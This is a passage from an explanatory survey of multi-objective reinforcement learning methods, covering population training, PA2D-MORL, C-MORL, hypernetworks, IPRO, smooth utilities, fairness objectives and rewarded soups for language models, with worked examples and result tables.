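The curve always rises with the weight but levels off at both ends. If $A = 100$, $a = 10$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 20$, the model predicts that the objective will rise by 116 at a weight of 0.9, rise by 20 at 0.5 and fall by 76 at 0.1. The algorithm fits the four parameters to earlier rounds of training that began at similar performance. There are few such rounds, so a more flexible model would be hard to fit.

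The algorithm selects pairs one at a time, treating each chosen pair's predicted outcome as already achieved. Suppose the front contains (1, 4) and (4, 1), and three candidates should lead to (2, 3.8), (1.9, 3.9) and (3.5, 2). Individually, they would add 2.8, 2.61 and 2.5 to the hypervolume above (0, 0). The algorithm chooses (2, 3.8). After that, (1.9, 3.9) would add only 0.09, while (3.5, 2) would add 1.5, so the next round of training also covers the other side of the front. The full criterion also penalises sparsity, the average squared gap between neighbouring outcomes.

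### Seven robots and several gaits

Xu and colleagues built seven tasks in a physics simulator. The half-cheetah, walker, swimmer and humanoid tasks trade speed against energy use. The ant task trades speed in one direction against speed in another, and the hopper task trades speed against jumping height. A second version of the hopper task adds energy use as a third objective.

They gave five other methods the same number of simulation steps and averaged the results over six runs. One method differed from theirs only in choosing policies and weights at random, so comparing the two is the cleanest test of the prediction model.

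| Task | Hypervolume compared with random choice | Hypervolume compared with best other method | Sparsity compared with best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | +1% | +0.3% | −60% |
| Hopper, two objectives | +7% | −0.5% | −58% |
| Swimmer | +8% | +6% | −49% |
| Ant | +15% | +1% | −67% |
| Walker | +17% | +9% | −43% |
| Humanoid | +45% | −0.2% | −50% |
| Hopper, three objectives | +11% | +3% | −89% |

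Prediction clearly works better than random choice. But MOEA/D, an older method that shares good solutions between neighbouring weightings, reached about the same hypervolume on the two-objective hopper and the humanoid. The more consistent benefit of prediction was a denser front, which gives users a better chance of finding a policy close to the trade-off they want.

Xu and colleagues then mapped the parameters of the stored policies to two dimensions and grouped them into clusters, which they call families. The walker had four families, each covering one continuous stretch of the front. Policies from different families could have different gaits, so a front that looks like one smooth curve may contain several gaits.

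Within a family, averaging the parameters of neighbouring policies gives a policy for a trade-off in between. On most tasks, the returns of these averaged policies were within 1% of the intended returns. At the boundary between families, the robot has to switch abruptly to another policy. Xu and colleagues concluded that one continuous family can't represent the whole front well.

Their algorithm also missed one end of the walker's front, where the robot is fastest and uses the most energy. A policy has to train for a long time without visible progress to reach this end. The model learns from past improvements, so it predicts little gain from that training, and the algorithm trains policies for other parts of the front instead. MOEA/D did find policies at this end.

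### A direction that improves every objective

Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, replace the prediction with a calculation. Each objective has a gradient $\mathbf{g}_i$, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises that objective fastest. Hu and Luo look for the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}} \Big\lVert \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathbf{g}_i \Big\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

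If the shortest weighted combination of the gradients isn't zero, a small enough step in that direction improves every objective. Suppose a policy has two parameters and its gradients are (3, 0) and (−1, 1). With equal weights, the combined direction is (1, 0.5), which raises the first objective at a rate of 3 but lowers the second at a rate of 0.5. The shortest combination has weights of about 0.29 and 0.71, and raises both objectives at a rate of about 0.53. If the shortest combination is zero, no small step improves every objective, and the policy may already be on the Pareto front.

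This direction leads towards the front but not along it, so following it may not fill gaps. Hu and Luo spread the policies out by dividing the space of outcomes into sectors and training one policy from each, chosen at random from the best few. After a third of the training, they also use half of the parallel runs for fine-tuning. They find the largest gaps between neighbouring outcomes and fill them by training the policies on either side in opposite directions. They also extend the ends of the front by training the best policy for each objective further on that objective.

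The table shows the average hypervolume over six runs:

| Task | Prediction-guided | PA2D-MORL without fine-tuning | Full PA2D-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (×10⁶) | 5.78 | 5.74 | 5.79 |
| Hopper, two objectives (×10⁷) | 1.91 | 2.13 | 2.21 |
| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 2.57 | 2.97 | 3.19 |
| Ant (×10⁶) | 6.28 | 6.24 | 6.81 |
| Walker (×10⁶) | 4.85 | 5.32 | 5.74 |
| Humanoid (×10⁷) | 4.48 | 4.29 | 5.12 |
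| Hopper, three objectives (×10¹⁰) | 3.77 | 3.76 | 3.89 |

The full method did best on every task, though its lead on the half-cheetah was small. Its results also varied less on most tasks. On the walker, the standard deviation fell from 0.56 to 0.12. Without fine-tuning, the method scored slightly below the prediction-guided method on four of the seven tasks, so much of its advantage comes from using fine-tuning to fill the gaps, not from the common direction alone. When Hu and Luo delayed fine-tuning until four fifths of the way through training, the humanoid's hypervolume fell from 5.12 to 4.49.

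### Moving along the front with constraints

*C-MORL* fills gaps in a different way. It first trains a few policies with fixed weights, then selects those in sparse regions of the front, along with the best policy for each objective. For each selected policy $\pi_r$, it improves one objective $l$ at a time and sets a minimum for the others:

$$\max_{\pi}\ V_l^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^{\pi} \ge \beta\, V_i^{\pi_r} \ \text{ for all } i \ne l$$

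With $\beta = 0.9$, a hopper policy that earns 1,000 for speed and 1,000 for height can lose up to 100 of its height reward to gain speed. The next step allows a further 10% loss from the new level, so the policy can gradually move along the Pareto front. The number of these constrained problems grows linearly with the number of objectives.

*C-MORL* tests its method on ten tasks and reports the highest hypervolume on all of them and the highest expected utility on nine. The largest task, heating a three-storey building, has nine objectives: comfort, energy cost and swings in power use for each floor. C-MORL finished this task within the 100-hour limit, but prediction-guided training, GPI-LS and another population method did not.

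However, the utility test for nine objectives used weights in steps of 0.5, which gives only 45 possible users, none of whom cares about more than two objectives. The result shows that the training is feasible, but it is weak evidence that the policies cover more complicated preferences.

### The choices these methods share

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) provides a framework for comparing algorithms that use decomposition. Decomposition means splitting a task with several objectives into single-objective problems, usually with different weights, so that each targets a different part of the Pareto front. A population method must then specify which policies to train and on which problems, what the policies share, and which results to keep.

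| Choice | Prediction-guided | PA2D-MORL | C-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which policy to train | Largest predicted gain for the set | One of the best in each sector, later also those beside gaps | Those in sparse regions and at the ends |
| In which direction | Weights with the largest predicted gain | Improve all objectives, later fill gaps | Improve one objective with minimums for the rest |
| What to keep | Undominated policies | Undominated policies | Undominated policies |

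Felten and colleagues also emphasise cooperation, such as using a policy trained for one problem as the starting point for another with similar weights. All three methods do this when they continue training an existing policy in a new direction. Felten and colleagues implemented their framework as modular software called MORL/D, and its versions performed about as well as the leading algorithms on their benchmark problems. MORL/D is the other population method that ran out of time on the nine-objective building problem.

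### Many policies or one network?

Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, compare a population with two kinds of single network on the same seven robots. The population comes from Xu and colleagues' algorithm. The first single network is the preference-conditioned policy that Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras (2022), in *PD-MORL*, introduced. The second is Shu and colleagues' own hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another network. For weights $\mathbf{w}$, it produces a policy with parameters

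$$\boldsymbol{\theta}(\mathbf{w}) = W f(\mathbf{w}) + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a shared starting policy, $f$ turns the weights into ten numbers, and the matrix $W$ turns these into changes to the policy's parameters. The table gives the average hypervolume over nine runs, with equally many policies from each method:

| Task | Population | Conditioned network | Hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
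| Half-cheetah (×10⁶) | 5.75 | 5.89 | 5.53 |
| Hopper, two objectives (×10⁷) | 1.96 | 0.58 | 2.05 |
| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 2.60 | 3.13 | 2.88 |
| Ant (×10⁶) | 5.79 | 7.05 | 7.49 |
| Walker (×10⁶) | 4.41 | 5.08 | 5.37 |
| Humanoid (×10⁷) | 4.69 | 1.66 | 4.32 |
| Hopper, three objectives (×10¹⁰) | 3.31 | 1.14 | 3.58 |

Basaklar and colleagues reported up to 25% more hypervolume than earlier approaches. In this comparison, their network beat the population by 15–22% on the swimmer, ant and walker, but did far worse on the humanoid and both hoppers, possibly because it relies on a few good solutions from an earlier stage, which it failed to find on those three tasks. It also trained for only 10 million steps, compared with 12 to 120 million for the other methods.

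The conditioned network took longer to train even though it used fewer steps. On the humanoid, its 10 million steps took about four days, while the population and the hypernetwork each completed 120 million in less than a day. The population has the advantage in a simulator, where steps run quickly, but the number of steps could matter more on a real robot.

Populations can also do badly when trained for few steps. *C-MORL* gave every method 1.5 million steps on the two-objective ant, about a thirtieth of the prediction-guided algorithm's default. That algorithm reached a hypervolume of 0.35 × 10⁵, compared with 2.55 × 10⁵ for the better of two preference-conditioned networks and 3.13 × 10⁵ for C-MORL. *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports higher hypervolume than earlier methods on seven robot tasks, with far fewer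 steps and lower hardware requirements.

The hypervolumes in *C-MORL* favour populations somewhat, because they include every stored undominated policy, whereas single networks are evaluated only at a fixed list of weights. Expected utility is a fairer comparison, and by that measure C-MORL's lead over the best conditioned network ranged from 37% on the two-objective ant to less than 1% on the humanoid.

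A single network needs much less storage than a large population of policies. On the three-objective hopper, Xu and colleagues' algorithm stored more than 1,000 policies. In Shu and colleagues' experiments, a walker policy has 11,150 parameters, and the hypernetwork's $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ together have 122,650, the same number as 11 separate policies. The hypernetwork also needs a small network for $f$, but it can produce a policy for any weighting of the objectives.

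Shu and colleagues also question whether separate families are necessary. On the walker, their hypernetwork's policies formed a single curve when mapped to two dimensions but had a larger hypervolume than the population. On the ant, the hypernetwork beat the population even when $f$ produced only one number. Xu and colleagues' policies start from different random parameters, so the separate families may partly reflect those starting points. Still, the population did better on the humanoid and the half-cheetah, so one family isn't always enough.

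A single network also doesn't guarantee that policies change smoothly with preferences. On the half-cheetah, two similar preferences gave clearly different policies, while many others gave policies in nearly the same corner of the front. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the flat and dented parts of the front, which weighted sums miss.

### Steering one humanoid

Users of a population can choose a policy by its measured outcomes, but users of a single network need the weights to control its behavior reliably. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) test this on humanoids that must walk as instructed while users adjust five aspects of walking style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness.

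The training algorithm has to combine these objectives at some point. It can add up the rewards immediately, or first calculate a separate advantage for each objective, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. It can also calculate a separate loss for each objective and then combine the losses, or calculate separate gradients and remove the parts that conflict before adding them.

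Huang and colleagues gradually raised the weight on one style at a time. Own response is how strongly that style's score rose, and leakage is how much the other styles' scores changed. Selectivity is the ratio of the two. They trained each version for 1.2 billion steps with three random seeds, in two separate software frameworks:

| Framework and point of combination | Hypervolume | Own response | Leakage | Selectivity |
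|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions, rewards | 0.316 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 1.61 |
| ProtoMotions, advantages | 0.109 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 2.16 |
| ProtoMotions, losses | 0.103 | 0.225 | 0.112 | 2.04 |
| ProtoMotions, gradients | 0.104 | 0.233 | 0.114 | 2.07 |
| MimicKit, rewards | 0.238 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 1.27 |
| MimicKit, advantages | 0.298 | 0.485 | 0.350 | 1.39 |
| MimicKit, losses | 0.290 | 0.500 | 0.352 | 1.42 |

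Keeping the objectives separate for longer reduced leakage in both frameworks, but it cut hypervolume by about two thirds in ProtoMotions and raised it by about a quarter in MimicKit. The frameworks differ in their robots, motion data and training details, and the experiments don't isolate the cause of the opposite effects. These results suggest that keeping the objectives separate for longer isn't always better, although it was for D³PO.

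The later combinations had lower leakage in ProtoMotions, but they earned only about half as much reward for following the walking instructions, and some of the controls barely worked. The own response for smoothness was 0.165 when the network combined rewards but 0.009 when it combined advantages, so in the second case a user who asked for smoother walking would have noticed almost no change.

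## Reaching policies that no weighted sum selects

Most methods for simulated robots combine the objectives in a weighted sum, so they tend to miss outcomes in the concave parts of the Pareto front, which is a serious loss for some users. In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues give the example of a submarine crew that has to repay a debt by a deadline. The crew keeps any treasure left after repaying the debt. If it returns late, it also pays a fixed fee plus the square of the delay, and if the treasure doesn't cover the debt, it goes to prison.

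If the crew on the original Deep Sea Treasure map has a debt of 40, a deadline of 15 steps and a fee of 100, it should fetch the treasure worth 50, as should the submarine with limited air. The convex coverage set contains only policies that leave the crew with a net loss or in prison.

### Why ordinary value updates fail

An agent can't simply put such a utility function into Q-learning, because the best next action may depend on what it has already collected. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two parties who should share rewards fairly. The utility is 0.8 times the smaller total plus 0.2 times the larger. The first step gives a reward of (10, 0), and at the second the agent chooses between two actions:

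| Second reward | Utility of this reward alone | Total of both steps | Utility of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 2 | (10, 10) | 10 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | (15, 5) | 7 |

An ordinary update uses only the rewards still to come, so it would choose (5, 5) in the second state and pass that value back, leaving the agent with a utility of 7 instead of 10. But (5, 5) is the right choice for an agent that reached the same state with no reward so far, so no single entry for that state is correct for both agents. Pareto Q-learning avoids the problem by keeping both vectors, but the sets it stores can become very large.

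A common remedy is to add the rewards collected so far to the state. This works for users who care about the utility of each run, but can produce the wrong policy for users who care about the utility of the average totals. Suppose the first reward is (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and the second step offers the same choice as before. An agent that maximizes the utility of each run takes (0, 10) after the first outcome and (5, 5) after the second. Its totals are (10, 10) and (5, 15), with an average utility of 8.5, compared with 7 for an agent that always takes (5, 5). But always taking (5, 5) gives average totals of (10, 10), which have a utility of 10, while the first agent's average totals are (7.5, 12.5), which have a utility of 8.5.

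Another option is to avoid value updates. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains one network that takes random numbers, drawn at the start of each run, as an extra input. After a batch of runs, the algorithm scores each return vector against the others, adds a bonus for being different, and makes the actions of high-scoring runs more likely. Different inputs gradually come to produce different trade-offs, including some that no weighted sum selects. The numbers have no meaning in themselves, so someone still has to find out which input gives which outcome.

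### Searching for outcomes one region at a time

*Divide and Conquer* introduces Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which can find the whole Pareto front for any class of policies. Like optimistic linear support, IPRO solves a series of single-objective problems and bounds how much of the front it might still be missing. It defines each problem by a target rather than a set of weights, and searches for a policy that beats the target in every objective.

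If the guinea pig in the maze is not allowed to choose at random, IPRO starts by maximising each objective separately, which finds stash 1 with (1, 0) and stash 2 with (0, 1). No outcome can have more than 1 of either food, so all Pareto-optimal outcomes lie in the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The first target is (0, 0), and the run returns stash 3 with (0.6, 0.6). IPRO can now rule out two parts of the square. Outcomes with no more than 0.6 of either food don't matter, because stash 3 is at least as good. Outcomes with more than 0.6 of both can't exist, or the run would have returned one of them. Any remaining outcome must lie in one of two rectangles, one with more hay and less carrot than stash 3 and the other with less hay and more carrot. The lower left corner of each rectangle becomes a new target, and the upper right corner is the best outcome that the rectangle could contain.

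| Run | Target to beat | Result | Largest possible distance to a missing outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0) | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0.6) | Nothing | 0.3 |
| 4 | (0.7, 0) | Nothing | 0.1 |
| 5 | (0.6, 0.4) | Nothing | 0 |

The second run finds stash 4, which no weighted sum selects. It is the only stash with more than 0.6 hay and any carrot. Finding it splits one rectangle into two smaller ones. The last three runs find nothing, so IPRO closes the remaining rectangles, starting with the largest. A designer who could accept a distance of 0.1 would stop after the fourth run.

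The last column comes from the upper corners. If $U$ is the set of upper corners, $V$ the set of outcomes found so far and $V^*$ the true Pareto front, then

$$\sup_{\mathbf{v}^* \in V^*} \min_{\mathbf{v} \in V} \lVert \mathbf{v}^* - \mathbf{v} \rVert_\infty \;\le\; \max_{\mathbf{u} \in U} \min_{\mathbf{v} \in V} \lVert \mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v} \rVert_\infty$$

Distance here means the largest difference in any one objective. The left side is the true error, which nobody can compute without knowing the front, but the right side uses only what IPRO has found. After the first run, for example, the upper corner (1, 0.6) is 0.4 away from stash 3, while the true distance from stash 3 to stash 4 is 0.2.

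*Divide and Conquer* proves that this bound never increases, and that IPRO gets within any chosen tolerance $\tau > 0$ of the front after finitely many runs. With a tolerance of zero, it converges to the exact front in the limit, under mild assumptions. If objective $j$ has a range that divides into $k_j$ intervals of length $\tau$, rounded up, the number of runs is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{d} k_j - \prod_{j=1}^{d} (k_j - 1)$$

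With ten intervals per objective, this allows up to 19 runs for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four. The method is therefore practical only for a few objectives, unless most regions close early.

### Beating a target in practice

Each run has to solve a constrained problem. One version maximises the sum of the objectives, on condition that every objective exceeds its target by at least $\tau$. The experiments instead maximise a formula that rewards beating the target $\mathbf{t}$:

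$$\min_j \lambda_j (V_j - t_j) + \rho \sum_j \lambda_j (V_j - t_j)$$

The factors $\lambda_j$ put the objectives on the same scale. The first part is the smallest margin over the target, which is positive only if the policy beats the target on every objective. The second part breaks ties. For instance, with a target of (0, 0), the outcomes (1, 1) and (1, 2) have the same smallest margin, but (1, 2) has a larger sum.

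The factor $\rho$ has to be small. In the second run above, with $\lambda_j = 1$, stash 4 scores $0.1 + 0.5\rho$ and stash 3 scores $0.6\rho$. If $\rho$ were greater than 1, the run would return stash 3 again, although it doesn't beat the target.

When a task is finite and its model is known, a planner can solve each constrained problem over stochastic policies in polynomial time. For deterministic policies with memory, even finding one that beats a given target is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The experiments therefore use neural networks, which may miss a solution. If they do, IPRO closes a region that still contains one, and its distance bound is no longer reliable. IPRO repairs its regions if a later run finds an outcome that contradicts an earlier result, but it can't detect other mistakes.

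The experiments compare IPRO with three learning algorithms inside it (PPO, A2C and DQN) against Pareto Conditioned Networks, which imitate the agent's own successful runs, and two methods that rely on weighted sums. The table shows how far each method's outcomes were from the Pareto-optimal outcome that they missed by most, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | Reacher, four objectives |
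|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

IPRO does well on Deep Sea Treasure, where the weighted methods can't find most of the front. The weighted methods come closest on Minecart, whose designers gave it a convex front. But with randomly drawn non-linear utility functions, IPRO with PPO or A2C had the smallest maximum utility loss there too. On the reacher task, where an arm has to stay close to four balls at once, A2C gave the best result.

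The learning algorithm matters a lot, since IPRO with DQN did worst on Minecart and second worst on the reacher. DQN estimates action values and uses the rewards of the current run in place of their average, the shortcut that misled the agent in the example with random first rewards. IPRO also needs more training than the methods that learn many policies together, and its published learning curves leave out a pre-training phase.

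### A utility function that bends

A preference-conditioned network can also reach more of the front if its designer replaces the weighted sum, for example with a Tchebycheff utility. This utility measures how far an outcome falls short of an ideal point $\mathbf{I}$, which is at least as good as any achievable outcome in every objective. It multiplies the shortfall in each objective by that objective's weight and scores the outcome by the largest weighted shortfall. The lower this number, the better the outcome. In the maze, suppose the ideal point is (1, 1) and the weights are 2/3 on hay and 1/3 on carrot. Both of stash 4's weighted shortfalls are 0.2. The largest weighted shortfalls of stashes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.27, so stash 4 is best.

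Kubo and colleagues use a smooth version of this utility:

$$u(\mathbf{V}, \mathbf{w}) = -\tau \log \sum_{i} \exp\left(\frac{w_i (I_i - V_i)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ sets the amount of smoothing. When it is close to zero, the result depends almost entirely on the largest shortfall, and larger values give the other shortfalls more influence.

The theory assumes that the agent may choose at random and that the task has finitely many states and actions. The achievable average outcomes then form a convex shape with flat faces. With a weighted sum, all the points on a face can tie for best. In the maze, for example, every mixture of stashes 1 and 3 scores the same at a hay weight of 0.6. The smooth utility prevents such ties because maximising it is the same as minimising the sum of exponentials, which is strictly convex. If two different outcomes tied for best, their midpoint would also be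 achievable and would score higher. So every preference with positive weights has exactly one best outcome.

Kubo and colleagues also prove that this outcome is Pareto-optimal and that every Pareto-optimal outcome is best for some weights. As long as no weight falls below a fixed positive minimum, the size of a change in the outcome is at most a constant times the change in the weights. With $\tau = 0.1$ and an ideal point of (1, 1), the maze gives these results:

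| Weight on hay | Best outcome, weighted sum | Best outcome, smooth utility | Chance of going to stash 1 under the smooth utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.60, 0.60) | 0% |
| 0.6 | Tie between (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0) | (0.67, 0.50) | 17% |
| 0.7 | (1, 0) | (0.78, 0.33) | 44% |
| 0.8 | (1, 0) | (0.91, 0.14) | 77% |

The rest of the time, the animal goes to stash 3. A user who gradually raises the weight on hay can therefore get every trade-off between the two stashes, on average. If the designer forbids random choice, the formula can still select stash 4, as in the example above, but the outcome then jumps from one stash to the next.

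### Changing the weights as the policy improves

The smooth utility isn't additive either, so ordinary value updates can't maximise it directly. Kubo and colleagues' algorithm, Concave Mirror Descent Policy Iteration (CMDPI), approximates it with a new weighted sum in each round:

1. Compute the value vector of the current policy.
2. For each objective, compute how much a small increase would raise the utility.
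3. Use these numbers as temporary weights, which turn the reward vector into an ordinary single reward.
4. Improve the policy for this reward, with a penalty for moving far from the current policy.

The temporary weights are

$$g_i = w_i \, \frac{\exp\big(w_i (I_i - V_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(w_k (I_k - V_k)/\tau\big)}$$

so an objective that is far from its ideal value gets more weight in the next round. Within a round, the reward is additive and value updates work as usual.

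The maze also shows why the steps have to be small. If the user's hay weight is 0.6 and the animal almost always goes to stash 3, the temporary weights are about 0.41 on hay and 0.12 on carrot, so stash 1 looks best. If the animal switched to it completely, it would have no carrot, and the weights would become 0.01 on hay and 0.39 on carrot. Stash 2 would then look best, but switching completely to stash 2 would make stash 1 look best again, so the animal would alternate between the two forever.

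With small steps, the method settles on taking stash 1 in one run out of six and stash 3 in the others. At that point the temporary weights are 0.3 and 0.2 and both stashes score 0.3, so there is no reason to move further. In general, the remaining gap in utility after $k$ rounds is at most a constant divided by $k$.

CAPQL's entropy bonus also makes outcomes change smoothly, but it keeps making the policy more random, which moves it away from the front. CMDPI's penalty compares the new policy only with the previous one, so its effect disappears once the policy stops changing. Kubo and colleagues computed outcomes for 100 preferences in a task with four states. Weighted sums found only the corners of the front. With CAPQL, denser outcomes were less accurate, while CMDPI's outcomes covered the front more evenly.

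These guarantees don't extend to neural networks, which Kubo and colleagues tested on eight MO-Gymnasium tasks with discrete actions and two to six objectives. Each method trained for two million steps with eight random seeds. The table gives average ranks among six methods, where 1 is best:

| Method | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 4.25 | 3.88 | 4.75 |
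| CAPQL | 4.12 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| PreCo | 3.75 | 3.38 | 4.75 |
| C-MORL | 4.12 | 3.62 | 2.38 |
| Smooth utility with an entropy bonus | 3.00 | 3.50 | 2.62 |
| CMDPI | 1.75 | 3.12 | 3.25 |

CMDPI has a clear lead in hypervolume. Its lead in expected utility is much smaller than the margin of error, which is about half a rank. Ranks also don't measure how large the differences were on any task.

The complete update was hard to keep stable with continuous actions, so Kubo and colleagues used the entropy-bonus version on eight simulated-robot tasks. Among methods that learn a model of the environment, this version ranked ahead of CAPQL and GPI-PD in both hypervolume and expected utility. Among methods that don't, it tied with the recent method COLA in hypervolume and was slightly behind in expected utility.

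### Fairness between objectives

Sometimes each objective is the welfare of a different party, and users disagree about how much inequality to accept. Siddique and colleagues measure fairness with the generalised Gini welfare function. It sorts the parties from worst off to best off, $V_{(1)} \le V_{(2)} \le \dots$, and computes

$$\phi(\mathbf{V}) = \sum_i w_i V_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > 0$$

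The utility in the two-step example is of this kind, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. When the weights are closer to equal, a higher total can make up for more inequality. A set of fair policies should contain a best policy for every such choice of weights.

This function is concave and piecewise linear because it equals the lowest weighted sum over all ways of assigning the weights to the parties. Siddique and colleagues conclude that the convex coverage set always contains a fair policy that is at least as good as any other. If the set includes mixtures of its policies, this follows from the earlier result about increasing utilities of average outcomes.

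The claim can fail without mixtures. Suppose three deterministic policies give (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). The first two form the convex coverage set, but with a weight of 0.8 on the smaller value and 0.2 on the larger, each has a welfare of only 0.2, compared with 0.45 for the third. The published proof uses a separate best policy for each assignment of the weights, but a fair policy has to do well under all of them at once.

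Tossing a fair coin between the first two policies gives an average of (0.5, 0.5) and a welfare of 0.5, so random choice can make a policy fairer, but one party still gets nothing in each run. Policies that remember past rewards can also be fairer because they can compensate whoever has received less so far, as the two-step example shows.

Siddique and colleagues built three algorithms on envelope Q-learning. The first replaces the weighted sum with the welfare function, the second also keeps track of the rewards collected so far, and the third also randomizes its choice of actions. One test task involves sea otters and the northern abalones they eat, both endangered. The other two are collecting three resources evenly and dividing advertising among seven products. Their algorithms achieved higher welfare than ordinary envelope Q-learning, GPI-LS and Pareto Conditioned Networks on all three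 tasks.

That comparison is one-sided because the other methods weren't trained to be fair. A more informative result is that fairness didn't reduce hypervolume. The third algorithm had the highest average hypervolume on every task, though on two tasks its lead was within the variation between runs.

### When every run counts

For users who care about the outcome of each run, Röpke and colleagues' distributional set includes some policies that the Pareto front leaves out. Röpke and colleagues extended Pareto Q-learning to learn this set. According to Chouaki and colleagues, this algorithm and a related value-iteration method work only with discrete states and actions. A third approach, by Cai and colleagues, generates a varied list of non-linear utility functions and then trains a policy for each one separately.

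Chouaki and colleagues share the training instead. Their network predicts a probability for each cell in a grid of possible future return vectors. To choose an action, the agent adds the rewards collected so far to every cell, applies the utility function to each total and averages the results. Averaging the returns before applying the utility function could make a gamble between two lopsided outcomes look balanced, as in Röpke and colleagues' two-treatment example.

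To train several policies at once, the algorithm assigns one learner to each utility function on a list. At every step, each learner selects an action, the algorithm carries out one of these actions at random, and all the learners train on the result. They can learn from each other's experience because Q-learning doesn't require a learner's data to come from its own policy.

They tested this on a fruit tree with two nutrients and five hand-picked utility functions. Shared training used 500,000 steps for all five functions, while separate training used 500,000 for each. The table shows the best result from five repetitions:

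| Utility function | Separate training | Shared training | Best of two earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two | 0.855 | 0.852 | 0.885 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.471 |
| Product | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.296 |
| Generalised Gini | 0.486 | 0.489 | 0.482 |
| Squared weighted distance from an ideal | −4.33 | −4.51 | −4.35 |

Shared training did about as well with a fifth of the steps, except on the last function. But each fruit has fixed contents, so a deterministic policy gets the same result in every run. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well shared training handles the uncertainty that the method was built for.

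The grid also grows quickly with the number of objectives. With 50 values per objective, it has 2,500 cells for two objectives and 6.25 million for four. The learners train only for the listed utility functions, so the resulting set of policies offers no guarantee to a user whose function isn't listed.

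## Language models that can be steered between rewards

Research on steerable language models mostly uses weighted sums again, because the main obstacle is the amount of computation that training takes. A language model is a policy that takes the text so far as its state and chooses the next token, a word or piece of a word, as its action. After training a model to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it, meaning they train it further for a narrower purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

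A developer may have separate reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity. Adding up their scores with fixed weights gives every user the same trade-off. Suppose two answers to a question about a drug score (0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.9) for helpfulness and harmlessness. With equal weights, the second answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, so the language model learns to give everyone the cautious answer. A nurse who puts a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness would prefer the first, 0.82 to 0.66.

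Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of a coverage set to this problem in *Rewarded soups*. They repeat Hayes and colleagues' objection to engineers settling such trade-offs before training, and cite a warning that human feedback often comes from a small group of paid workers, mostly in the United States.

Direct training, the obvious way to build the set, fine-tunes a separate model for each choice of weights. With weights in steps of 0.1, this takes 11 runs for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four.

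### Averaging the parameters of specialists

Rewarded soups needs only one run per reward. Each run starts from the same model and trains a copy on a single reward, which produces a specialist with parameters $\theta_i$. For a user with weights $w_i$, the method then averages the parameters:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_i w_i\, \theta_i$$

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a parameter that is 0.10 in the first specialist and 0.20 in the second becomes 0.13. The result is an ordinary model of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run. If the user can't state any weights, the developer can try several averages on example prompts and keep the one the user likes best.

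It is surprising that this works at all, since a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues assume that for every reward $k$,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i w_i\, \theta_i\Big) \ge \sum_i w_i\, R_k(\theta_i)$$

where $R_k(\theta)$ is the average reward of the model with parameters $\theta$. If two specialists score 0.8 and 0.4 on some reward, their equal average must score at least 0.6. The right side is also what a mixture policy would earn by picking a specialist at random for each prompt, so the condition only makes averaging as good as a coin toss. A second, stronger assumption is that the averaged models cover the whole Pareto front.

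Both assumptions depend on the common starting point, which keeps the specialists' parameters close together. Networks trained from scratch don't satisfy the first assumption. Longer fine-tuning could also move the specialists' parameters further apart, but Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps in two tasks and still got good results.

The main experiments used LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. In one task, it summarised news articles, with one reward for completeness and another for faithfulness to the article. One article was about mobs in Malawi that attacked suspected vampires. The completeness specialist's summary mentioned the United Nations, the US embassy and the no-go zones they declared. The faithfulness specialist's summary was only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." The averaged models produced summaries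 between these two.

To compare whole fronts, Rame and colleagues used a reversed form of hypervolume, the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower numbers are better:

| Task | Rewarded soups | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
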